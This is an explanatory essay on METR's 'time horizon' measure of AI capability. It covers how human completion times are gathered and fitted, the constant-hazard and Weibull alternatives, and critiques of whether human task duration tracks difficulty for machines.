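# Human completion time as a measure of how hard tasks are for AI

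## What it means to measure a task by human time

The time horizon measures how capable an AI system is in units of human working time. A system with a time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025, and it has since become the best-known single figure for AI progress. METR measures a task's difficulty by human time, which is how long a skilled person takes to complete the task successfully, so a task that takes people eight hours counts as harder for a machine than one that takes them eight minutes.

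### The need for a common unit

Researchers usually measure AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that yield a score. Often soon after a benchmark appears, AI systems get nearly everything on it right, which leaves better systems little room to score higher. Researchers call such a benchmark saturated and build a harder one, but a score of 60% on the new benchmark has no known relation to 60% on the old one.

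Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, an essay on METR's work, includes a chart of past benchmarks in which each curve measures something different, so nobody can join them into one series. Someone who looked at the speech recognition scores in 2013 might have guessed the 2015 scores, but could not have known that reading comprehension would take off after 2016. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR paper that introduced the time horizon, adds that benchmark makers often choose artificial tasks, and often keep only the questions that current systems do badly on, which biases any comparison with people. No existing test could measure both GPT-2, a 2019 language model that barely managed a coherent paragraph, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model that writes complex programs.

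Human completion time seemed like a way to compare very different tasks because every task has one. Answering a trivia question and debugging software for a week have little else in common, but we can place both on the same scale by timing a person doing them.

### Earlier forms of the idea

Educational testing faced the same problem decades earlier. Stenner (1996), in *Measuring Reading Comprehension with the Lexile Framework*, pointed to a yearbook that reviewed 97 reading comprehension tests but gave no way to convert raw scores between them. He compared this with the late seventeenth century, when some 30 temperature scales competed in Europe. His remedy was to tie reading scores to the difficulty of text, which doesn't depend on any particular test. He and his colleagues gave several hundred test items to about 3,000 students and fitted an equation that predicts an item's difficulty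 from the length of its sentences and the rarity of its words. They then fixed the scale by setting beginners' primers at 200 Lexiles and encyclopedia articles at 1200. A reader's score is the level of text at which the reader is predicted to have 75% comprehension, a definition that Lexile still uses. The time horizon is defined in the same way, with 50% success in place of 75% comprehension and human time in place of sentence length and word rarity.

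Stenner treated sentence length as an indicator of a text's difficulty, not a cause of it. In ordinary prose, sentence length tends to increase with the complexity that burdens a reader's memory, but an editor can shorten the sentences of a passage and leave it harder to read. The prediction fails when sentence length no longer tracks that complexity. Stenner found that the equation did not fit poetry, recipes, menus or shopping lists, and he confined it to continuous prose.

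The proposal to rate machines by the time people need came from Richard Ngo (2023), in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work, and Ngo wanted to replace the question of whether a system is one with a matter of degree. His term "t-AGI" covers any system that outperforms the majority of human experts at most kinds of intellectual task when each expert may spend only a time t on it. A one-second AGI would have to win at trivia and at recognising objects, a one-minute AGI at questions about short texts and simple jobs on a computer, a one-hour AGI at exams and legal opinions. A one-month AGI would have to do better than experts at founding a company or writing an operating system. Ngo thought that the systems of 2023 were one-second AGIs and close to being one-minute AGIs. (Kwa and colleagues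 also credit Joseph Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra, who used similar concepts in reports of 2020.)

A commenter on Ngo's post objected that summarising a 10,000-page book and doing original design work on a new kind of lidar, a laser instrument for measuring distance, each take a person about a month, yet language models would probably manage the summary soon and the design work never. Ngo partly disagreed about the summary, since an expert given a month would produce a very good one. But he granted that machines would not master all tasks of the same length at the same time. He wrote that his framework implied they would master them closer together than one would otherwise expect.

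### How METR computes a time horizon

Ngo's definition covers most cognitive tasks, and nobody has a representative sample of those. Kwa and colleagues considered only software and research work, and computed the horizon on a task suite, a fixed collection of 170 tasks from three sets.

| Set | Tasks | Human time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick the one of four files that most likely contains a password |
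| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples (56 minutes) |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours each | Write a program for a graphics processor that computes running totals as fast as possible |

METR wrote SWAA to supplement the existing HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, because HCAST's shortest tasks take people about a minute, which was too long to tell the weakest models apart. It wrote the SWAA tasks before trying any AI system on them. Every task is self-contained, and a program scores the solution. METR has since enlarged the suite. The current version, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical study of METR's public data.

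METR then pays baseliners, professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years of experience on average, to attempt the tasks under timed conditions. They work in the same environment as the AI systems and earn bonuses for succeeding and for being quick. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the remaining times, so successes after 30 and 120 minutes give a human time of 60 minutes. When there are no usable timings, METR uses estimates. For RE-Bench, people instead had eight hours to get as good a result as they could. Every RE-Bench task counts as eight hours long, and an AI system passes if it matches the average score of people who spent seven to nine hours.

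Then the AI systems attempt the tasks. Each runs inside a scaffold, software that lets the model issue commands and see the results. Kwa and colleagues ran each system about eight times on each task; METR now does six runs. Each run is scored as a success or a failure, and tasks that give partial scores have a threshold for success.

Finally METR fits a success curve to each system's results, which gives the system's probability of success as a function of human time. If p is the probability of success on a task and t the task's human time in minutes, the curve has the form

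log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b · log₂(t)

The left side is the log-odds of success, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. It is zero when success and failure are equally likely, positive when success is more likely, and negative when it is less likely. Because log₂(1) is zero, a is the log-odds on a one-minute task. The slope, b, is how much the log-odds fall each time human time doubles. Statistical software finds the a and b that best match the system's successes and failures. METR gives less weight to each task in a large family, so that twenty variants of one puzzle do not dominate the result.

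To get the 50% horizon, set the left side to zero. Then log₂(t) = a/b, and the time horizon is

t = 2^(a/b)

For any other probability q, the horizon is 2 raised to the power (a − log(q / (1 − q))) / b. Kwa and colleagues write the same curve with the horizon itself as one of the two fitted numbers.

### A worked example

For a hypothetical system with a time horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6, a is 0.6 × log₂(60), or about 3.54.

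A 15-minute task is two halvings below the one-hour horizon. Each halving adds 0.6 to the log-odds of success, so the log-odds are 1.2, the odds are about 3.3 to 1, and the system succeeds about 77% of the time. A four-hour task is two doublings above the horizon, so the log-odds are −1.2 and the system succeeds about 23% of the time. On an eight-hour task, it succeeds about 14% of the time.

At the 80% horizon, the odds of success must be 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Dividing that by the slope gives 2.31, the number of times the 60 minutes must be halved, which leaves about 12 minutes. This fivefold gap is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

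The slope matters as much as the horizon to anyone using the system. A second invented system with the same 60-minute horizon but a slope of 1.0 would succeed at 88% of 15-minute tasks and 12% of four-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon would be 23 minutes. The 80% horizon comes from the same fitted curve as the 60-minute horizon, and a curve with only two adjustable numbers cannot fit the easy tasks and the hard tasks independently. If a system improves only at very long tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and its 80% horizon can fall.

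### Difficulty without a stopwatch

METR took the shape of its curve from item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing that estimate the difficulty of tasks and the ability of test-takers together from successes and failures. In the simplest version, which goes back to the statistician Georg Rasch, the log-odds of success equal the test-taker's ability minus the task's difficulty. Researchers don't need to know beforehand which tasks are hard, because a task is rated difficult if only the strongest test-takers solve it, and a test-taker is rated able if they solve such tasks. When the test-takers are AI systems, the difficulty inferred from which systems solve a task is called its latent difficulty.

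Kwa and colleagues kept the curve from item response theory, but they set a task's difficulty equal to the logarithm of its human time and estimated only the numbers that describe the AI system. METR can therefore compute one system's horizon without the results of any other, and can express it in minutes and hours. Ability scores in item response theory have no such unit. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, compares one index of that kind to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 is not really the same increment as the step from 85 to 100.

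Nguyen and Fithian call METR's approach "capability anchoring" and name the Lexile scale as a precedent. But Stenner fitted the Lexile equation to the difficulties observed among students before using it to rate texts. Kwa and colleagues used the logarithm of human time as their measure of difficulty without first doing such a fit, and could only check afterwards how well the curves fitted.

### Common misreadings

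The time horizon is measured in the time a person takes to do a task, not the time an AI system can work by itself. Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, corrected this misreading and others he often came across in a January 2026 METR note, *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*. When an AI system succeeds at a task, it is typically several times faster than the person, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR publishes its current figures. A system could also run all night and fail at a task that takes a person ten minutes, and its running time would not enter the calculation.

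A two-hour horizon also does not mean that one can safely hand over every task shorter than two hours. Kwa notes that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because reliability is critical and errors are hard to spot. The first invented system above has a one-hour horizon, but its success rate reaches 98% only at tasks of about 40 seconds. Even that figure would be a guess, since METR's data are not enough to determine the high-success end of the curve. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require around 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of human completion times. He adds that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work one can automate, because a system that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways that take more labour to fix.

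A model's time horizon is the human completion time of tasks at which it is expected to succeed 50% of the time, so it can fail some shorter tasks and complete some longer ones. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a data page from a research organisation that tracks AI progress, introduces the horizon as the longest task a model can complete, although it then describes the method correctly. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes but solved several tasks that take people more than four hours. GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time at roughly a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% therefore reflects both variation between runs of the same task and differences between tasks.

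The measure also depends on what counts as one task and whose time is measured. METR's long tasks are ones that are hard to split among people, such as debugging a complex system in which every repair exposes a new fault. METR would not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel in an hour. The time measured is that of someone new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that a freelancer or a new hire could do in two hours. An experienced member of the team might need much less time.

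The number is also less exact than some readers think. METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that he did not know whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its task suite cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

In the original paper, Kwa and colleagues projected that within five years AI systems would automate many software tasks that take people a month, if the trend held and their results carried over to real software work. The most widespread misreading concerns this projection. Second Thoughts reports that many people took it as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years.

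### Who relies on the number

Evaluators use the time horizon to judge whether a system could do dangerous things without human help. METR cannot test every model and tends to prioritize evaluations that help assess risks from autonomous AI. Kwa and colleagues chose one month of work, about 167 hours, as the level to watch, partly because new employees start to be useful after about a month. They could not rule out that a system with a one-month horizon could cause catastrophic harm, even at 50% reliability.

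Forecasters extend the trend in time horizons into the future. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, a critical essay, recounts that the time horizon fed into the timelines forecast of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid AI progress. Such forecasts can depend heavily on how the horizon is assumed to grow. According to Kwa's METR note, changing how quickly that growth speeds up in a later model from AI Futures can move the arrival of a fully automated programmer anywhere between 2028 and 2050. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR's chart also helped prompt calls to slow AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

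All of these people assume that tasks that take a person longer are harder for an AI system. Nguyen and Fithian distinguish two properties that human time must have for this assumption to hold. One is predictiveness, which is how well human time forecasts whether AI systems succeed at a task. If 10-minute and 100-minute tasks were about equally hard for AI systems, the success curve would be nearly flat between them. A tiny improvement in a system could then move the point where its curve crosses 50% from 10 minutes to 100, which would be a tenfold increase in its horizon.

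Comparability means that multiplying human time by the same factor raises difficulty by the same amount anywhere on the scale. METR's formula assumes this, because the log-odds of success fall by the same amount, b, each time human time doubles, whether from one minute to two or from eight hours to sixteen. An increase in a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore covers the same distance on the chart as an increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours, but nobody can tell from the human times alone which increase was harder to achieve.

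## Arguments that duration should, or should not, track difficulty for a machine

The main reason to expect longer tasks to be harder for a machine is that they have more steps, and it can fail at any of them. The main reason for doubt is that an hour of human work includes reading, remembering, typing, waiting and thinking, some of which a machine does with almost no difficulty.

### The constant-hazard model

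Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, turned the argument about steps into an equation in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He used survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. Its basic quantity is the hazard rate, the risk that something that has lasted until now will fail in the next moment. Ord proposed that an AI system has a constant hazard rate for each minute of human time. Under this assumption, on a task that takes a person an hour, a system that has not already failed is as likely to fail in the fiftieth minute's worth of work as in the first.

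Radioactive atoms decay in this way, and Ord likewise gives every AI system a half-life, which equals its 50% time horizon. If T50 is that horizon and t is a task's human time, the probability of success is

S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. Ord uses this to explain why a system that can do a day's work cannot finish a two-day task simply by doing a day's work twice. If it has a 50% chance of getting Monday's work right, it has only a 25% chance of getting both Monday's and Tuesday's right.

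The model also fixes the 80% horizon. Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives 2^(−t/T50) = 0.8, and taking the base-2 logarithm of both sides gives

t = T50 × log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32 × T50

The 80% horizon must therefore be about a third of the 50% horizon for every system. METR's curve has a separate slope for each system, so it allows any ratio.

The equation holds if a task consists of many steps, the system must get every step right, and failures at different steps are independent. The steps can differ in length. For example, one 60-minute task, six 10-minute tasks in a row, and a 20-minute task followed by forty 1-minute tasks all have the same chance of success. The equation doesn't allow for recovery from a mistake, so Ord took its good fit as a hint that AI systems rarely correct their errors.

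When Ord wrote, the best system METR had measured was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. From that, Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR had found 15, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He also drew his curve over METR's results for six systems and judged, without a formal comparison, that it fitted about as well as METR's curve, even though his has one adjustable number instead of two.

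A constant hazard rate fits human results less well. METR's baseliners succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would put their success rate at about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but it was still above 20%. This may be because people are better at catching their own mistakes. Ord pointed out that the pattern could also come from pooling strong and weak baseliners, because the strong ones account for most of the successes on long tasks.

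### A test on Claude Opus 4.5

Claude Opus 4.5, which METR measured on its original task suite in late 2025, is a harder case for the model. The system's 50% horizon was 289 minutes (4 hours 49 minutes), so the model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. METR's figure was 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR's 50% and 80% horizons determine its whole curve for the system, so we can compare that curve with the model's at other task lengths.

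| Human time | Success under a constant hazard | Success on METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 93 minutes | 80% | 66% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 9 hours 38 minutes | 25% | 40% |
| 19 hours 16 minutes | 6% | 31% |

Compared with a constant hazard, Opus 4.5 did worse on short tasks and better on long ones. One explanation is that the hazard falls as a task goes on, perhaps because a system that has got through the early decisions has understood the problem. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant hazard for this reason. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds one number, k, to Ord's equation:

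S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^k)

The hazard is constant when k is 1 and falls when k is below 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI system, mostly near 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. But a k of 0.6 would still give Opus 4.5 an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have a k closer to the human value, which would have explained the gap. Hamilton's estimate for it was instead close to those for other AI systems, and Ord wrote that he was puzzled.

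A falling curve of this kind can also arise when the hazard is constant within each task but differs between tasks. Suppose that a system has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of the tasks and 10 hours on the other half. Its overall 50% horizon is about 97 minutes. A single constant hazard with that 50% horizon would predict an 80% horizon of 31 minutes, but the true figure is about 20 minutes because the difficult half causes many failures even at short lengths. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

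Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a mixture of constant hazards can reproduce METR's curve exactly whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon is about an eleventh of its 50% horizon. Hazards that rise during a task can also produce the same curve, so the curve alone cannot show how the hazard changes within a task.

Zhao then looked at repeated runs. To succeed twice on a task, a system has to face the task's hazard twice without failing. If the hazard is constant, this is as hard as succeeding once on a task twice as long. The equivalent single task is more than twice as long if the hazard falls, and less than twice as long if it rises. In METR's data, Zhao found no system whose 95% interval clearly indicated a falling hazard. For the five strongest systems on the original suite, including Opus 4.5, the intervals indicated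 a rising one.

This result depends on several assumptions that METR's data cannot confirm, such as that difficulty varies as much among short tasks as among long ones. On the newer suite, the result disappears when Zhao keeps only tasks with times from baseliners. A rising hazard could also mean only that difficulty for AI systems grows faster than human time. Zhao concludes that settling the question would require an experiment that gives systems the same task at several lengths.

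Part of the shortfall comes from the way METR fits its curve. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success in the results of a later system, Claude Opus 4.6. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, while the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the whole curve. That month METR also corrected a mistake that had made all its curves slightly too flat. The mistake had lowered the 80% horizons, including the 27 minutes for Opus 4.5. Errors in the human times also flatten the curves.

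The comparison is therefore evidence against a single hazard rate for all tasks, but not against the idea that risk builds up over steps. Two other findings are also evidence against a single rate. Repeated runs on the same task mostly have the same outcome, which would be unlikely if each failure were a matter of chance. And Nguyen and Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems, although a single rate would give the longer tasks 15 times the total hazard.

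### David Rein's defence of task length

In an interview on episode 47 of the AXRP podcast, recorded in September 2025, David Rein, a METR researcher and co-author of the time horizon paper, gave a different reason for using human time. He wanted to explain why AI systems can solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems, which very few people can, but often fail at errands only slightly harder than booking a flight.

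Most benchmarks treat a question as harder if fewer people can answer it, which mainly measures expertise. Rein hopes that timing only experts who succeed removes most of the effect of knowledge. The times would then be closer to a measure of how many actions a task requires, and therefore of a system's ability to pursue a goal over many actions.

The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, worried that this would make tasks look more alike than they are. Someone who knows the methods can multiply 67 by 34 by hand or solve a simple differential equation in a couple of minutes, but the equation seems harder. Rein answered that METR intends to exclude this kind of difficulty, because AI systems have plenty of knowledge and are limited by something else.

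METR could have measured difficulty by the share of people who fail. Rein thinks failures carry less information than successes, since a baseliner may fail because of boredom, broken software or unfamiliarity with one tool. The failure rate also depends heavily on who attempts the task. He expects people's difficulty ratings to also track expertise, and he has a similar objection to using the market price of the work. In the 1940s, people were paid to multiply ten-digit numbers, which was slow and expensive, so a forecaster relying on price would have expected machines to take a very long time to learn it, but electronic computers soon did it easily.

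That example is as much a problem for human time as for price, since the multiplications were expensive because they took so long. Rein's argument works only if the length of a task reflects the number of actions a machine must take. He has tried to count actions directly and found it hard to get useful results. METR reports that AI systems take fewer actions than people, because they often write a program in one go and need to look up less. Rein acknowledged that METR had compared human time with some alternatives, but certainly not all.

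### What an hour of human work contains

A programmer who spends an hour on a task may read documentation for twenty minutes, type for fifteen, wait five for a test to run, and think for the rest. A language model can read the documentation in seconds, if it hasn't already learned it in training, and writes code much faster than a person, so only the thinking is likely to be comparable.

Suppose a system fails only on the thinking part of a task, and its chance of success halves with every 60 minutes of human thinking the task requires. Two tasks each take a person an hour. The system succeeds 94% of the time on the one that takes 5 minutes of thinking and 55 of reading and typing, but 56% of the time on the one that takes 50 minutes of thinking and 10 of reading and typing. Human time would still be a good guide to difficulty if thinking made up the same share of every task, because doubling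 the total would double the thinking. Human time becomes a worse guide the more that share varies between tasks.

The clearest cases of work that is slow for people and quick for machines involve knowledge or routine. Ord gives rote mathematics as an example. Learning how an unfamiliar software library works can take a programmer an hour, while a model trained on the library's manual can start at once.

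Many tasks are quick for people and hard for AI systems. Ord mentions simple spatial reasoning and predicting how everyday objects will move. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* adds moving a computer cursor, which many systems could not do in 2025. In its January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because the systems see poorly. It also estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

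Human completion time does not always measure human effort. In the May 2026 article *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus suggested testing whether an AI can watch a new two-hour film and discuss its plot sensibly. This takes everyone two hours because the film is two hours long. A film twice as long would double the human time but make the discussion only a little harder.

### Marcus and Davis's "flawed premise"

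A year earlier, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had criticized the measure itself in *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025). They praised the care METR had put into its tasks but said that its graph had a flawed premise. The graph listed counting the words in a passage as a two-minute task. Marcus and Davis objected that the time depends almost entirely on the passage's length, just as the time to answer a question depends on its length, the reasoning it needs and how well the person knows the subject.

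Marcus and Davis thought one could probably collect one set of word-counting and question-answering tasks that take people 30 seconds on average, and another set that take 20 minutes, and find that GPT-4 got half of each set right. GPT-4's horizon of four minutes would then be an accident of which tasks METR chose. They also asked where songwriting belongs on the graph, since Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon and Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for five years.

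METR can answer that it would not treat counting the words in a long passage as one long task, because several people could split up the passage and count in parallel. But by leaving out tasks that are long only because they repeat something short, METR removes some of the clearest cases in which length doesn't match difficulty, so the relation it finds between the two applies to the kinds of task it includes.

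Marcus and Davis are right that a different collection would give a different horizon. METR's March note calls the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty in its results. It doesn't follow that human time is uninformative within a collection. A doctor could pick a group of patients in whom age and blood pressure are unrelated, and this would not show that the two are unrelated in patients generally. What matters is whether human time predicts success on tasks that nobody chose in order to produce or hide the relation, and only data can show that. Songwriting is outside METR's method altogether, because no program can decide whether a song has succeeded. (The complaint that the vertical axis is arbitrary also applies to other benchmarks, none of which has units of equal size.)

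In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objected more narrowly to the 50% success threshold. METR had found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and some commentators concluded that the system had outgrown the test. Marcus replied that it had done so only at 50% success, and that there was plenty of room left at 80% or 95%. He considers unreliability the main problem with current AI systems, and argues that a graph based on 50% success does not address it.

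METR replies that it has too few tasks to measure a 99% horizon, and that a few faulty ones could badly distort the result. It expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, which are close to each other. This is a good reason to publish the 50% figure, but users can't learn from it how reliable a system is. For Opus 4.5, the constant-hazard model implies a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while METR's curve implies about seven seconds. Ord also found a large gap when he compared Hamilton's Weibull curve with METR's. Both fit the data almost equally well, but the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as METR's.

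Marcus objects more to how people use the measure than to the idea that longer tasks are harder. Even if longer tasks were always harder for machines, the 50% horizon would be of little use for judging work that requires 99% reliability.

### "The 'Length' of 'Horizons'"

*The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, questions whether difficulty can be measured in time. Claude Shannon took about five years to work out information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard. Tasks can be hard because they need energy, computation, persuasion or scientific insight, and the essay questions whether time is a common measure for all of these. It also argues that if a time horizon measures agency, it should help describe differences between people, yet nobody would explain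 Isaac Newton's achievements by the length of his time horizon.

One commenter replied that the time horizon could be useful for AI systems even if it is uninformative about Newton, because AI systems differ from people. Working memory limits much of what people can do and explains a good deal of the variation in human intelligence, but it might explain almost nothing among aliens with a vastly larger working memory, since something else would limit them. This argument defends the time horizon but weakens the case for human time as a measure of difficulty. If different things limit people and machines, there is less reason to expect the same tasks to be hard for both.

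Another commenter compared the time horizon to scaling laws, which describe how a language model's prediction errors shrink as developers add data and computing power. Scaling laws have been useful even though nobody derived them from first principles. The commenter argued that METR's results are likewise an observed regularity that doesn't need a theory of difficulty. The essay's author broadly agreed but thought there was much more evidence for scaling laws.

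The essay's other main objection is what it calls benchmark bias. A program can score a task only if somebody already knows what a correct solution looks like, and developers can train AI systems on those tasks, so benchmarks will tend to overstate what the systems can do on other tasks. Naam makes the same point about tests that a machine can mark in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

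METR has responded by adding different tasks. Its November 2026 update includes work that calls for judgement, and AI systems did worse on that work than on coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That fits the essay's prediction. The essay also draws a stronger conclusion, comparing forecasts of transformative AI from METR's tasks to forecasts of the moon landing from Stone Age canoeing records. A co-author of the METR paper replied that the paper included tests of how well its results carried over to other kinds of task, but the essay's author still considered those tests too narrow for predictions about world-changing abilities.

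### Correlation and shared cause

These disputes often conflate two claims. One is that human completion time correlates with AI failure on some set of tasks. The other is that tasks are hard for machines for the same reasons they are hard for people, so whatever makes a task take a person longer also makes a machine more likely to fail.

Human completion time and difficulty for AI can be correlated without sharing a cause. For example, people who write test tasks may put more difficult ideas into the long ones, and AI systems might fail because of the ideas rather than the length. In that case, adding an hour of routine typing to a ten-minute task would multiply its human time by seven but hardly change its difficulty for a machine. Sentence length has the same weakness as a measure of reading difficulty in Stenner's Lexile scale.

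Some uses of the time horizon require only that human time correlates with AI success. To predict whether a system will complete a new software task similar to those in METR's suite, it is enough that human time has predicted success on such tasks before. The same is true of tracking progress across successive systems on one suite. Ranking two systems that attempted the same tasks doesn't require human time, because we can count their successes.

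Other uses are justified only if there is reason to believe that the relation between duration and difficulty holds beyond the tasks tested. METR's suite has no tasks longer than about 30 hours, so extending its results to month-long projects means assuming that whatever makes eight-hour tasks harder than one-hour tasks will make month-long projects harder still. Applying a software horizon to law or medicine requires a similar assumption, as does treating a one-month horizon as the ability to replace a month of an employee's work.

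There is some evidence that longer tasks are harder for people and machines partly for the same reason. METR's human baseliners also succeed less often as tasks get longer, as they would if longer tasks gave both people and machines more chances to go wrong, although some baseliners gave up out of boredom. A commenter on the LessWrong essay suggested that the number of possible plans multiplies with every step, so a longer task usually requires more searching, and human time roughly measures how much. This assumes that typing, reading and simple calculation take up little of that time.

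If human completion time and difficulty for AI do not share a cause, changes in how developers train AI systems could break the correlation between them. For example, a system trained heavily on long software tasks that a program can score could become reliable at eight-hour programming tasks but still fail at ten-minute tasks that need good eyesight or judgement. Human time would then be a poor predictor of failure across all the tasks, even if it still worked for programming.

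The correlation between human completion time and difficulty for a machine could also break down because people get better tools. Once an office bought calculators, a clerk could multiply two ten-digit numbers in seconds instead of many minutes, but the task was no easier for a machine than before.

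## How the human times are measured and how far they can be trusted

The human time measured for a task depends on who attempts it, what they already know, how METR pays them and which attempts METR keeps. Some errors in these times change every time horizon by the same factor, which makes the horizons wrong as numbers of hours. Errors that affect long tasks more than short ones can also change how fast horizons seem to grow.

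### How METR times people

METR recruited the baseliners for HCAST, the set that contains most of the tasks longer than a minute, mainly through its employees' professional contacts. Most had attended one of the world's top hundred universities. *Against the METR graph*, a critical essay by Nathan Witkin from January 2026, quotes the details from METR's paper on HCAST. About 140 people made 563 attempts, roughly four each, for $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses. The bonus for succeeding at a task was half the person's hourly rate multiplied by the average time that all baseliners spent on it. The fastest person also received their full rate multiplied by that average. On a task that takes two hours on average, a baseliner who earns $80 an hour could gain $80 for succeeding and another $160 for being fastest.

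METR records the baseliners' screens and voices to check for cheating, which on HCAST includes using forbidden AI tools. RE-Bench allowed AI tools, so AI systems there were compared with people who may have had help from AI. From about 460 attempts on HCAST tasks, Kwa and colleagues kept 286 successful ones, or three to four for each task with at least one success.

METR used different people and a different timing method for the shortest tasks, called SWAA. Its own employees did these tasks in a web application, which started timing after they had read the general instructions and stopped when they chose an answer. The usual setup adds seconds or tens of seconds, which would make up most of the measured time for a two-second task. Both the people and the timing method therefore change at about the one-minute mark. AI success rates also jump there, although the tasks themselves change too.

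Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This overhead makes short tasks look closer in length than they are. If two tasks need 2 and 8 minutes of work, plus 4 minutes of overhead each, METR records 6 and 12 minutes, a ratio of 2 instead of 4. Participants also spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things a language model is likely to know already, such as how to forward a network port.

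### Why only successful attempts count

METR discards failed attempts for two reasons. Using them properly would require estimating how the chance of success on each task rises with the time a person spends, which would take many more attempts. Many people also failed for reasons that don't apply to AI systems, such as boredom. The pay scheme added to these failures, because stuck baseliners could often earn more by guessing quickly and moving on to another task.

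abstractapplic (2025), in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, distrusted the resulting times. Baseliners could drop tasks when they weren't making progress, METR mostly stopped them at eight hours, and only the successes entered the average.

Suppose five people would need 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours to finish a task. If they all finished, the geometric mean would be 4 hours. But if the two slowest give up after 6 hours, METR averages only the other three times and records 2 hours. The recorded time is half as long because it leaves out the people who would have taken longest.

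Whether 2 hours is the wrong figure depends on why those two people were slow. If they were slow because the task has many traps that an AI system can also fall into, 4 hours is the better guide to its difficulty. If they were slow because they had never used a software library that language models know well, leaving out their times may make the human time more useful.

Kwa and colleagues expect the bias to be largest on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the baseliners succeed, and they think the measured times for those tasks may be too short. Survival analysis could use the failed attempts too. If someone gives up after six hours, that would count as evidence that the task takes longer than six hours. Kwa acknowledges in METR's January note that this method would lengthen the measured times.

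### Averages, estimates and noise

The times of different people on the same task roughly follow a log-normal distribution, in which most people are fairly close together and a few take very long. The geometric mean gives those few less weight, and Kwa and colleagues found that it predicts AI performance better than the arithmetic mean. If two people succeed after 30 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is 60 minutes and the arithmetic mean is 75. Across METR's data, the arithmetic mean is also about 25% higher. The arithmetic mean would be the better choice for an employer budgeting for many such tasks, since the total cost depends on it.

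If nobody attempted a task, or nobody succeeded, a METR researcher estimates its time, sometimes after consulting an expert. Kwa and colleagues used estimates for 21 of the 97 HCAST tasks in the original suite. About a third of the 228 tasks in the current suite have estimated times, according to remarks by David Rein reported in a blog post by MindStudio, a software vendor. METR's November 2026 update adds tasks with far longer estimated times, according to Newsroom America.

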